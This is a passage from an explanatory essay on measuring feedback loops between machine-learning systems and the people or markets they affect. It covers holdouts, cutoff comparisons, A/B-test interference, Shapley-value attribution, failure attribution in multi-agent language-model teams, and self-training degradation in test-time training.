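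If the two districts' true crime rates differ slightly, at 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, but only after an extremely long time. That district's records would have to grow about 30 billion-fold for patrols to go from an even split to 90:10. The shift is much faster if old records expire or the rates differ more. In simulations with expiring records, based on estimates of drug use in Oakland, all patrols ended up in a district that had 57% of the two districts' crime.

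Crimes that residents report can help keep patrols in line with true crime rates, because the reports don't depend on where police patrol. If reported crimes and crimes discovered by patrols count equally, the paper's formula gives that district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that they don't.

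### Random choices and unexposed groups

The officer in this model chooses a district at random with known probabilities, which makes a correction possible. If 90% of patrols go to A, Ensign and colleagues discard 90% of the crimes that patrols find in A and 10% of those they find in B. When true crime is equal, this leaves the same number of records for each district, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In their simulations, the corrected records settled near the true split of crime between the districts.

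The correction fails if a district has no chance of a visit, because there are then no records to adjust. A system that always picks its top choice therefore needs *randomised exploration*, which means making a small share of its choices at random. Detecting a small difference this way can take many random choices. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% crime rate from an 11% one, at the usual 5% significance level, the police would need nearly 15,000 random patrols in each district.

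Exploration shows what would happen if the system chose differently now, but not what people would be like if the system had never existed. A listener who hears a randomly chosen song may still have tastes that years of recommendations helped to form.

To measure that influence, a developer needs a *holdout*, a group that never encounters the model. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that the US Department of Education ran in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. About half the schools, chosen at random, adopted a system that warns staff which students may drop out. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. Assigning whole schools captures effects that spread between classmates, but it makes the results less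 precise because the trial compares 73 schools rather than 38,000 independent students. Students in the holdout also miss any benefit from the system.

People who have stopped using a system are a poor substitute for people who never used it. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment on the social network X, in which the feed algorithm moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after the algorithm was switched off, so comparing those users' opinions before and after the switch-off would have made the algorithm seem to have little effect.

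*Staggered deployment* only delays the model in some places, which is easier to justify than withholding it. But the analysis can go wrong if the effect builds up slowly. Suppose region A gets a model a year before region B, and its effect grows by one point a month in each. During B's first six months, outcomes rise by six points in both regions, so an analyst who compared B with A would find no effect. The analyst should instead compare B with regions that don't have the model yet, which is possible only until the rollout is complete.

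### Just above and below a cutoff

When a system sorts people at a cutoff, researchers can estimate the effect of the sorting without an experiment by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity design*. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled pupils high risk if this estimate, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%. Pupils on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike if they are close to it, but the state advised schools to help the high-risk group first. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label probably caused the jump.

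Perdomo, Britton and colleagues estimated that labeling students high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles in the state, but the study can't rule out no effect. Farina and Perdomo cite it as showing a jump in graduation at the cutoff, which is a firmer claim than these figures support.

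The estimate is imprecise because the method uses only people near the cutoff, here 1,888 of roughly 215,000 pupils. A study would need about four times as many to detect an effect of this size reliably. The result also applies only to people near the cutoff. For example, *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) found that students who narrowly failed their first attempt at a course were less likely to drop out than those who narrowly passed. The paper explicitly limits this finding to students at the margin, so we can learn little from it about those who failed badly.

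The Wisconsin estimate also shouldn't be read as the effect of extra help because the state didn't prescribe what schools should do with the scores or systematically record what they did, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes. If the true effect is zero, the labels may have prompted no help, or the help may not have worked. The gap could also overstate the overall benefit. If a counsellor moves time from pupils just above the cutoff to pupils just below it, those below might gain 3 points while those above lose 2. The measured gap would be 5 points, but if the groups were equally large, the average gain would be only half a point.

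The system underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, as it would if its warnings had helped them. Among White pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating, 80% graduated. But a five-point effect from the warnings could explain only a small part of that 45-point error.

The study also does not measure a complete loop. The state trained new models every year, but only on pupils whose graduation results it already knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so a pupil's label could affect a later model only after about five years.

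### Comparing successive versions

A developer who has deployed several versions of a model can estimate sensitivity, the amount the data change per unit of change in the model. The simplest estimate divides the distance between two versions' data by the distance between the versions. Suppose version 1 predicts 10 for everyone and the mean outcome is 14, while version 2 predicts 12 and the mean outcome is 15. The mean outcome rose by 1 and the prediction by 2, so the estimate is 0.5.

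This estimate attributes the whole change in outcomes to the model. To check it, the developer could deploy version 1 again for an equal period. If the mean outcome is now 15.2, outcomes were rising for other reasons. Version 1's two periods average 14.6, so version 2 added only 0.4 and the sensitivity is about 0.2. The check takes little effort, but it assumes that the outside trend is steady and that people respond to version 1 as they did before, which will be false if version 2 has changed them permanently.

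Comparing similar versions also gives a less precise estimate. If the sampling error in the difference between the two means is 0.14, the error in the estimated sensitivity is 0.07 for versions that are 2 apart, but 1.4 for versions that are 0.1 apart. When retraining converges, successive versions get closer together, so the loop becomes harder to measure.

Sensitivity is the largest ratio over all pairs of models, so even a perfect measurement of one pair gives only a lower bound. For neural networks, it makes more sense to measure the distance between predictions than between weights, because two networks with very different weights can behave identically.

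### How far could a firm move its users?

A small sensitivity doesn't mean that a firm has little influence. If outcomes move by 0.1 per unit of change in the model and the firm can change the model by 20 units, it can move them by 2. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this total influence. For each action the firm could take, they compare each user's data now, z, with what the data would be under that action, z′. *Performative power* is:

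the largest value, over all possible actions, of the average expected distance between z and z′

The investigator chooses which users and data to study, such as how long viewers spend on one kind of video. The investigator doesn't have to define the firm's market, a step that is often the hardest part of a competition case. If performative power is low, the firm can't gain much accuracy by steering people, so training on current data is close to the best it can do. In the paper's theoretical model, competition reduces this power, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services can have none.

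Nobody can test every possible action, but the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on the largest possible effect. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) obtained such a bound for Google Search without Google's cooperation. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Over five months and about 57,000 searches on Google and Bing, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page also had advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66%.

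This is good evidence that ranking affects clicks, at least among these volunteers. It doesn't show how those clicks affect later rankings, which is the other half of a feedback loop. The extension also reordered the results separately for each search, so people had little chance to adapt. If Google put worse results first for months, users might learn to look further down or switch to another search engine, and the effect could shrink.

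A browser extension can rearrange a page, but it can't retrain the model behind it. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes this as a common problem for outside researchers, who lack direct access to platforms' infrastructure and know little about the experiments that platforms run themselves. Researchers can sometimes use past changes to a system instead. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention earlier work that used clicks from periods when a search system ranked results in different ways.

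### When the test groups affect each other

Platforms usually measure a change with an *A/B test*, which gives two randomly chosen groups different versions and compares the results. This works if one group's version doesn't affect the other group. A recommender that learns from both groups breaks this condition.

Suppose a new feature directly raises viewing by 10 minutes a week, and the shared recommender adds half of the average total rise to everyone's viewing. In a test on half the users, viewing rises by 15 minutes in the group with the feature and by 5 in the other. The difference of 10 minutes is the direct effect. It leaves out the effect of the loop, which added the same 5 minutes to both groups. If the platform then gives the feature to everyone, viewing rises by 20 minutes.

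A system's learning can also make an effect outlast the test. In a large randomised experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a platform's temporary campaign for a social good made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended, an effect that measurements taken only during the campaign would have missed. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted.

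In a shared market, a test can find a benefit that disappears when everyone adopts the change. Suppose 100 sellers compete for a fixed 1,000 sales, and half get a tool that raises their sales from 10 each to 12. The others fall to 8, so comparing the two groups suggests that the tool adds 4 sales per seller. Once every seller has the tool, each sells 10 again.

A test can also miss a real effect. If researchers had given pricing software to only one petrol station in each of the German two-station markets, they would probably have found no effect, because margins rose only where both stations had it.

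The remedy is to randomly assign whole markets or communities to each version and give each version its own model and data. This leaves far fewer units to compare, and each model learns from less data than a shared one would. Effects can still spread between groups through buyers who shop in several markets or friends in different communities.

### Slow changes that reach everyone

Even a well-separated test can end too soon to detect a slow effect. Suppose an assistant strengthens a habit by 0.2 percentage points a month. A one-month test that can only detect differences of at least one point would miss this, although the effect would reach 12 points in five years. A cutoff comparison would also miss it if people on both sides of the cutoff changed together. When a company updates every user's model on the same day, as in the WildChat study, researchers can only compare the periods before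 and after the update, and many other things may have changed as well.

Keeping one part of the system fixed can at least show that another part has changed, as the comparisons of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena did. A long-term holdout group could test whether better AI had raised the voters' expectations, provided that its members also avoided rival assistants and weren't influenced by friends who used them. Few people may meet those conditions once assistants are common. The developer would also have to choose the group before launch, because people can't undo years of using an assistant.

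## Which part caused the behaviour?

A developer may know how strong a feedback loop is but not which part to repair after something goes wrong. Suppose a search agent copies the wrong date for a flight, and a booking agent buys the ticket without checking the date against the customer's request. The customer loses $600. We can ask which step changed the outcome, how much each agent contributed to the loss, and who is accountable for it.

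These questions need different evidence. To find out whether a step changed the outcome, we compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Either a correct date or a check would have saved the money, so both mistakes changed the outcome. To divide the loss between the agents, we also need a rule for sharing it. The answerable party may be a company that let an agent spend $600 without approval, even though the company took no step in the run.

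### Why shares of a joint effect are not unique

In this example, the two mistakes together always cause the $600 loss, and neither causes any harm alone. If we measure each agent's contribution by the loss that correcting its mistake would have prevented, each contributed $600, for a total of twice the actual loss. Neither contributed anything if we instead measure the harm each mistake does alone. The facts give us no reason to prefer either measure, because the loss comes entirely from the combination. Similarly, each of the two coupled learners described at the start is stable alone, and cutting either link stops the errors from growing.

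The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing such a total. We add the components one at a time, record how much each changes the total, and average each component's changes over every possible order. Here, the wrong date and the missing check each add nothing when they come first and $600 when they come second, so each averages $300.

This is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the total, components with interchangeable effects get equal shares, a component that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares of two separate losses add up to the shares of the combined loss. The answer is unique once we accept these properties, but a developer might reasonably want others. For example, the shares don't show which repair would help:

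| Hypothetical case | Loss from wrong date alone | Loss from missing check alone | Loss from both | Saved by correcting only the date | Saved by adding only the check | Shapley shares (date, check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes needed | $0 | $0 | $600 | $600 | $600 | $300, $300 |
| Either mistake enough | $600 | $600 | $600 | $0 | $0 | $300, $300 |
| Unequal effects | $200 | $0 | $600 | $600 | $400 | $400, $200 |

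The developer can prevent a loss that requires both agents' mistakes by repairing either agent, but if either mistake alone is enough to cause the loss, the developer has to repair both. The Shapley shares are the same in both cases.

The shares also depend on how we count components. Suppose we count the booking agent's model and its missing approval rule as separate components, and the loss requires both of them as well as the search agent's wrong date. Each of the three then gets $200. The search agent's share falls from $300 to $200, although the agent itself hasn't changed.

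### Tracing an extreme event to earlier actions

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) applied the Shapley value to simulated economies, financial markets and social networks populated by language-model agents. They treated every action by every agent as a component. To remove an action, they replaced it with a safe one that experts had chosen, then reran the simulation. An action's score is its average effect on a measure of risk, such as the risk of soaring inflation.

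Four agents that each act five times produce 20 actions. Each action can be present or absent, which gives more than a million combinations, so the researchers estimated the scores from random samples. In tests of this size, a sample of 1,000 typically gave scores almost identical to the exact ones.

They then added up the scores at each time step to find when most of the risk had built up. In the simulated economy it built up early. On average, 46% to 79% of the run still lay between that point and the extreme event, depending on which language model played the agents. The figure was 3% to 22% in the financial market and below 2% in the social network. If these results are right, someone who studied only the last few steps before the inflation would miss most of its origins.

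However, the method leaves out how agents react to one another. When it replaces an action, the other agents either repeat what they did in the original run or take safe actions themselves, so they never respond to the change. Suppose one trader's sale frightened nine others into selling. Without the first sale, the nine would probably have kept their shares, but the method makes them sell anyway. It therefore assigns much of the crash to the nine later sales, and a chain reaction can look like a sudden shock. This might partly explain the late origins in the market and the social network. The researchers could let the other agents choose again, but the results would then vary from run to run and take more computation to estimate.

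The scores also depend on which actions the experts choose as safe. A sale of shares may score high if the safe alternative is holding them, but it will probably score lower if the alternative is selling half as many.

### Finding the decisive error

Failures in teams of language-model agents can be hard to trace. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a false fact or a misdirected message may pass through several agents before anything visibly goes wrong. Finding the agent and the step that caused such a failure is called *failure attribution*.

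Most researchers working on this task look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalise this test in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. An agent's action at a given step is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one makes the run succeed. If several actions pass the test, the earliest is the root cause. In the flight example, this is the wrong date. Choosing the earliest action breaks the tie, but it doesn't show that the search agent contributed more than the booking agent.

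Who&When, the most widely used benchmark, consists of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the decisive error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *DCFA* that 126 of the runs come from automatically generated teams and average about 9 steps, while the other 58 come from hand-built teams and average about 52.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, is built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then fails, so the point where the error entered is known. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs.

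Researchers usually report how often a method identifies the right agent and how often it identifies the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step. The table gives some recent results on Who&When. In the simple baseline, a model inspects the log one step at a time. *DeFA* (2026) tested this baseline with three models.

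| Method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | All 184 | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| Causal graph (Wang, Wu and colleagues) | 126 shorter runs | 77% | 52% |
| Causal graph (Wang, Wu and colleagues) | 58 longer runs | 78% | 29% |
| *DCFA*, with its best model for each set | 126 shorter runs | – | 53% |
| *DCFA*, with its best model for each set | 58 longer runs | – | 24% |

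The methods use different underlying models, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them. In the table, the best methods identify the right agent in about three quarters of runs, but miss the right step in about half of the shorter runs and most of the longer ones.

Near misses are common but deserve little credit. In *DeFA*, step-by-step prompting came within three steps of the label about 60% of the time. But in a nine-step run, always guessing the middle step would come within three steps of seven of the nine possible answers. Misses can be large on longer runs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports many errors of more than 30 steps when a small language model analysed the hand-built teams' runs.

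Some tests also give the investigator help that would be missing in practice. Who&When supplies the correct answer to each task. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs most of its tests without that answer, noting that real investigations often lack it. *BLADE* (2026) also withholds the answer and removes background data that would reveal where someone had inserted an error.

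### When several attributions are valid

Low step accuracy may partly reflect the labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to examine 289 runs independently and mark every step they thought had caused the failure. The experts disagreed about the step in up to about 60% of cases. If two experts agree on only 40% of runs, a model that reasoned exactly like one of them would score 40% against the other's labels. By that standard, step accuracies between 24% and 53% look less poor.

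In and colleagues report that language models can find many of the experts' attributions if researchers sample several answers from each model. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated the models. This is plausible, but a model that names more steps also has more chances to match an expert, so the result should be compared with random guesses of the same number of steps.

Experts who agree on the facts may still mark different steps because they imagine different corrections. We can say whether a correction would have rescued the run only after we specify it. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The first might mark the decision to write code, and the second a later bug in that code. Either correction could have rescued the run.

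Wang, Wu and colleagues have tried to reduce this ambiguity by reconstructing how errors spread. They divide the log into subtasks and build a graph that links each step to the earlier outputs it used. Their method works backwards from a failed subtask. If a faulty step received sound inputs, the method treats that step as the source of the error; otherwise it continues upstream. It also drops errors that a later agent corrected.

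Such a graph can separate an original error from its consequences, but it doesn't show what each agent should have done. In one of the paper's examples, a coordinating agent noted that a place had to be within five minutes' walk, and a web-browsing agent ignored this limit two steps later. The cause could be an omission by the coordinator or carelessness by the browsing agent, depending on how we think they should have divided the work.

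Correcting a single step may also not be enough to make the run succeed. For such cases, *DCFA* defines the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one run, the agents had to find the missing character in a piece of code. A web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinator passed them on at step 9, and a third agent made up a solution at step 12. The method identified step 12 as the decisive error because correcting either earlier step helped but didn't fully resolve the failure.

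This method scores the steps by correcting them in chronological order and having a language model predict how much each correction improves the final answer. Nobody reruns the original agents to check the predictions. A Shapley value would average over all possible orders, whereas this method uses only one, and the choice of order affects the scores. If the failure requires two errors, correcting the earlier one is enough to fix the answer, so the earlier step gets the whole score. If either error alone would cause the failure, the answer is fixed only after both are corrected, so the later step gets the whole score. The paper sensibly presents the method as an aid to human diagnosis and warns against using it to assign accountability automatically.

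Inserting errors avoids some of this guesswork, because the original run succeeded without them. But a later agent might still have caught the error, and *DeFA* notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. Chance can also produce false labels if the agents regenerate the rest of the run after the insertion. If a team fails a task 20% of the time even without an inserted error, about 20% of harmless insertions would precede a failure and look decisive. Repeating each run several times would expose most of these cases.

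Other failures are visible only across the whole interaction, such as when two agents make reasonable but incompatible assumptions. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore first checks whether the full log supports, contradicts or leaves open each type of error, then looks for the agents responsible for the supported ones. More than one agent may be responsible.

### Harm without a decisive step

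A harm may have no decisive step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government-funded report, uses the term *diffuse causation* for harm that many individually reasonable actions produce together.

Suppose 50 companies' purchasing agents each order 10 extra units of a component as a precaution, but the supplier can make only 300 extra units. The orders total 500, causing a shortage. Cancelling any one order would still leave 490. To prevent the shortage, at least 20 of the agents would have had to act differently. The Shapley value assigns each agent 2% of the harm, which is fair in a sense but doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

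Suppose only 31 agents had placed the same order. The total would be 310, and cancelling any one order would reduce it to 300 and prevent the shortage. Each agent's order would then be decisive, even though the agent placed it for the same reason as before. Whether a step is decisive can therefore depend entirely on how many others acted in the same way.

Searching the 50 orders for the decisive error would at best turn up an arbitrary one. A more useful fix would be to show every agent the remaining capacity or to limit the total ordered, which only the supplier or the marketplace operator could do.

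### Testing a causal path by experiment

Researchers who can rerun a system can test what caused its behaviour instead of inferring it from a log. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) provides a clear example. In *test-time training*, some of a model's weights keep changing while the model is in use, so that it can retain information from text it can no longer see. If the model learns from its own text, each update also changes the model that will write the next piece of text.

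In the main experiment, each model read about 8,000 tokens of a book (a token is a word or part of a word) and then generated most of a stream of 128,000 tokens. It updated its weights after each chunk of about 1,000 tokens. A control version also generated and read its own text, but discarded the updates. The researchers regularly paused both versions to measure how well they predicted later passages from the same book, then restored each model's exact state so the tests couldn't affect the rest of the stream.

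The researchers measured the average loss over many tokens, in *nats*. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. When the average rises by one nat, the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

Learning from generated text added 3.01 nats to the loss for a model labelled 125M (for 125 million parameters), 6.00 nats at 760M and 0.40 nats at 3B (3 billion). These increases mean that the typical probability of the correct token fell by factors of about 20, 400 and 1.5. For the smallest model, it was about 1 in 30 under the control and 1 in 600 under self-training. The models differed in their earlier training as well as in size, so the results don't show how the harm depends on size.

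The damage built up slowly, and the two versions were still close after the first 8,000 generated tokens. The researchers also found it in Qwen3-4B, an open model, which worsened by 1.23 nats when they used a standard training method at the higher of two learning rates. The same method improved Qwen3-4B by 0.17 nats when the model learned from human text, so learning during use was not harmful in itself.

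### Freezing and replay

The researchers next froze the generator, so that an unchanging copy of the model generated all the text and a separate copy trained on it. The learner still updated just as often on generated text, but its updates could no longer affect the text it trained on next. This removed 98.3% of the harm at 125M and 98.8% at 760M. The researchers didn't report this test at 3B. The learner's weights moved further from their starting point than in the closed loop, so the size of the change can't explain the harm.

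Freezing the generator also kept the text varied, whereas text in the closed loop became almost entirely repetitive by the end. To find out how the degraded text harmed the models, the researchers saved it and gave it to models that had adapted to different books. In one pass, a model processed the text without learning from it, and in another it started from the same state, processed the same text and kept the updates.

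In the 125M model, reading alone added 1.606 nats to the loss on human text, because the degraded text was still in the model's context. Reading and learning together added 3.874 nats, so learning accounted for the other 2.268. In the 3B model, learning added only 0.193 nats beyond the effect of reading, but it raised the average loss for every book the researchers used.

Luo and colleagues claim only to have located the path that leads to the damage, not to have divided the blame into percentages. The feedback produces degraded text, the text does harm while it is in context, and learning stores more harm in the weights. Freezing the generator removes nearly all the harm because it stops this process at the start. The replay total of 3.874 is also higher than the 3.01 nats in the main experiment, so it isn't a breakdown of that figure.

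We also can't calculate Shapley shares for reading and learning, because nobody measured the harm from learning without reading. The measured 2.268 nats is the harm learning adds when the model also reads the text. If learning alone caused 1 nat of harm, the shares would be 2.24 nats for reading and 1.63 for learning. If it caused 3 nats, they would be 1.24 and 2.63.

A further test isolated the effect of single updates. The researchers copied a 125M model just before it processed a generated chunk, then kept the update in one copy and discarded it in the other. After a history of self-training, keeping the update improved prediction of that chunk by 0.035 nats on average and worsened prediction of the next human passage by 0.038. The harm to prediction of human text grew from 0.006 nats early in the stream to 0.113 late in it. Testing an update only on the text that produced it can therefore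 miss that it made the model worse.

The effects behind these averages varied widely. Late in the stream, the average penalty for learning from eight-chunk passages was 0.75 nats, but the median was below 0.01. Only 12 of 72 late comparisons exceeded 0.5 nats, and all 12 came from four of the 24 recorded texts. So even in a controlled experiment, a component's average effect may be close to its effect in only a few cases.

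### What evenly spaced human text changed

The researchers also replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with human text, using a separate set of eight books and the 125M model.

| Human chunks | Spacing | Longest run of generated chunks | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 105 | 100% |
| 5 | Even | 17 | 87% |
| 11 | Even | 8 | 37% |
| 21 | Even | 4 | 7% |
| 33 | Even | 3 | 6% |
| 33 | In bursts | 12 | 60% |

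The timing of the human text mattered as well as the quantity. Eleven evenly spaced chunks worked better than 33 delivered in bursts. Human text acts as an anchor, as outside labels do for a drifting judge, but here it seems to work mainly by interrupting the loop before errors build up.

Developers can also check each update against human text before keeping it. With this check, the final loss was within 0.07 nats of the control at 125M and within 0.02 at 760M. The check rejected more than 90% of the updates from generated streams, but accepted 89 of 113 from a stream of human text. Resetting the weights every eight chunks was simpler and removed 94% of the harm, but kept only 44% of the benefit of learning from human text.

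The same approach worked on an online shopping task, where the check used task rewards instead of human text. An agent that kept only the updates that passed the check succeeded 18.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for one that kept no updates from its own actions and 10.5% for one that kept them all.

### When the other component is a person or a market

These experiments were so informative because the researchers could copy a model's exact state, hold one part fixed and rerun the rest. Nobody can copy a person just before a conversation and compare the two versions afterwards.

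Researchers can still freeze the model and observe how people change, or show recorded output to new people, as Glickman and Sharot did. But they must compare groups, which gives only average effects. Suppose 30% of people who use an assistant suffer some harm, compared with 20% of a randomly chosen group who don't use it. If the assistant never protects anyone from this harm, it caused a third of the cases among its users. The experiment doesn't identify which third, so it can't show whether the assistant harmed a particular person.

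Freezing a decoder after its user has adapted to frequent recalibration also won't show what would have happened if the decoder had stayed fixed from the first day.

In a market, freezing one participant changes the situation we want to explain. If a rival's price is fixed, a seller can undercut it without the rival responding, so the experiment removes the threat that may have kept prices high. The German two-station petrol markets resemble the flight example. Removing either station's pricing software might have prevented the rise in margins, but we couldn't tell from that how much of the rise each station caused.

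The method of attribution may also affect how companies design their agents. If regulators always held responsible the agent that acted at the earliest decisive step, companies would have a reason to build agents that make fewer early decisions and pass information along unchecked.

### Who is answerable

A step can change an outcome without harming anyone, so answerability also requires a standard for harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using *contrastive* causation, which concerns why one outcome occurred rather than another, and compares the value of the actual outcome with a default. The choice of default can determine whether someone was harmed. For example, the machine that steered people to its own optimum harmed them if the default is the human-led equilibrium, but not if the default is the Nash equilibrium.

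Responsibility also doesn't have to add up to 100%. If different companies run the search agent and the booking agent, and each could have prevented the whole $600 loss, we can reasonably hold both fully answerable for failing to do so. Only the compensation has to add up to $600, and the Shapley value is one way to divide it, but a court might give more weight to which company could have foreseen the loss or prevented it more cheaply.

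Reid and colleagues use the word *principal* for the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, and to whom we ultimately attribute its actions. If one company runs every agent, it can compensate the customer first and use failure attribution only to decide what to repair. If the attribution is then off by a few steps, engineers lose some time. If several companies run the agents, the same error could make the wrong company pay. Each company may also hold only part of the record, so the companies need shared logs and a reliable way to identify agents before anything goes wrong.

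Responsibility is harder to assign when causation is diffuse, because every principal may have acted reasonably. In the shortage example, the best candidate is whoever could have limited the total orders. There may be no such party on the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. Policymakers would then have to assign someone in advance the duty to monitor and limit total orders, because even with a perfect record of the 50 orders, investigators couldn't show that any one agent had made a mistake.
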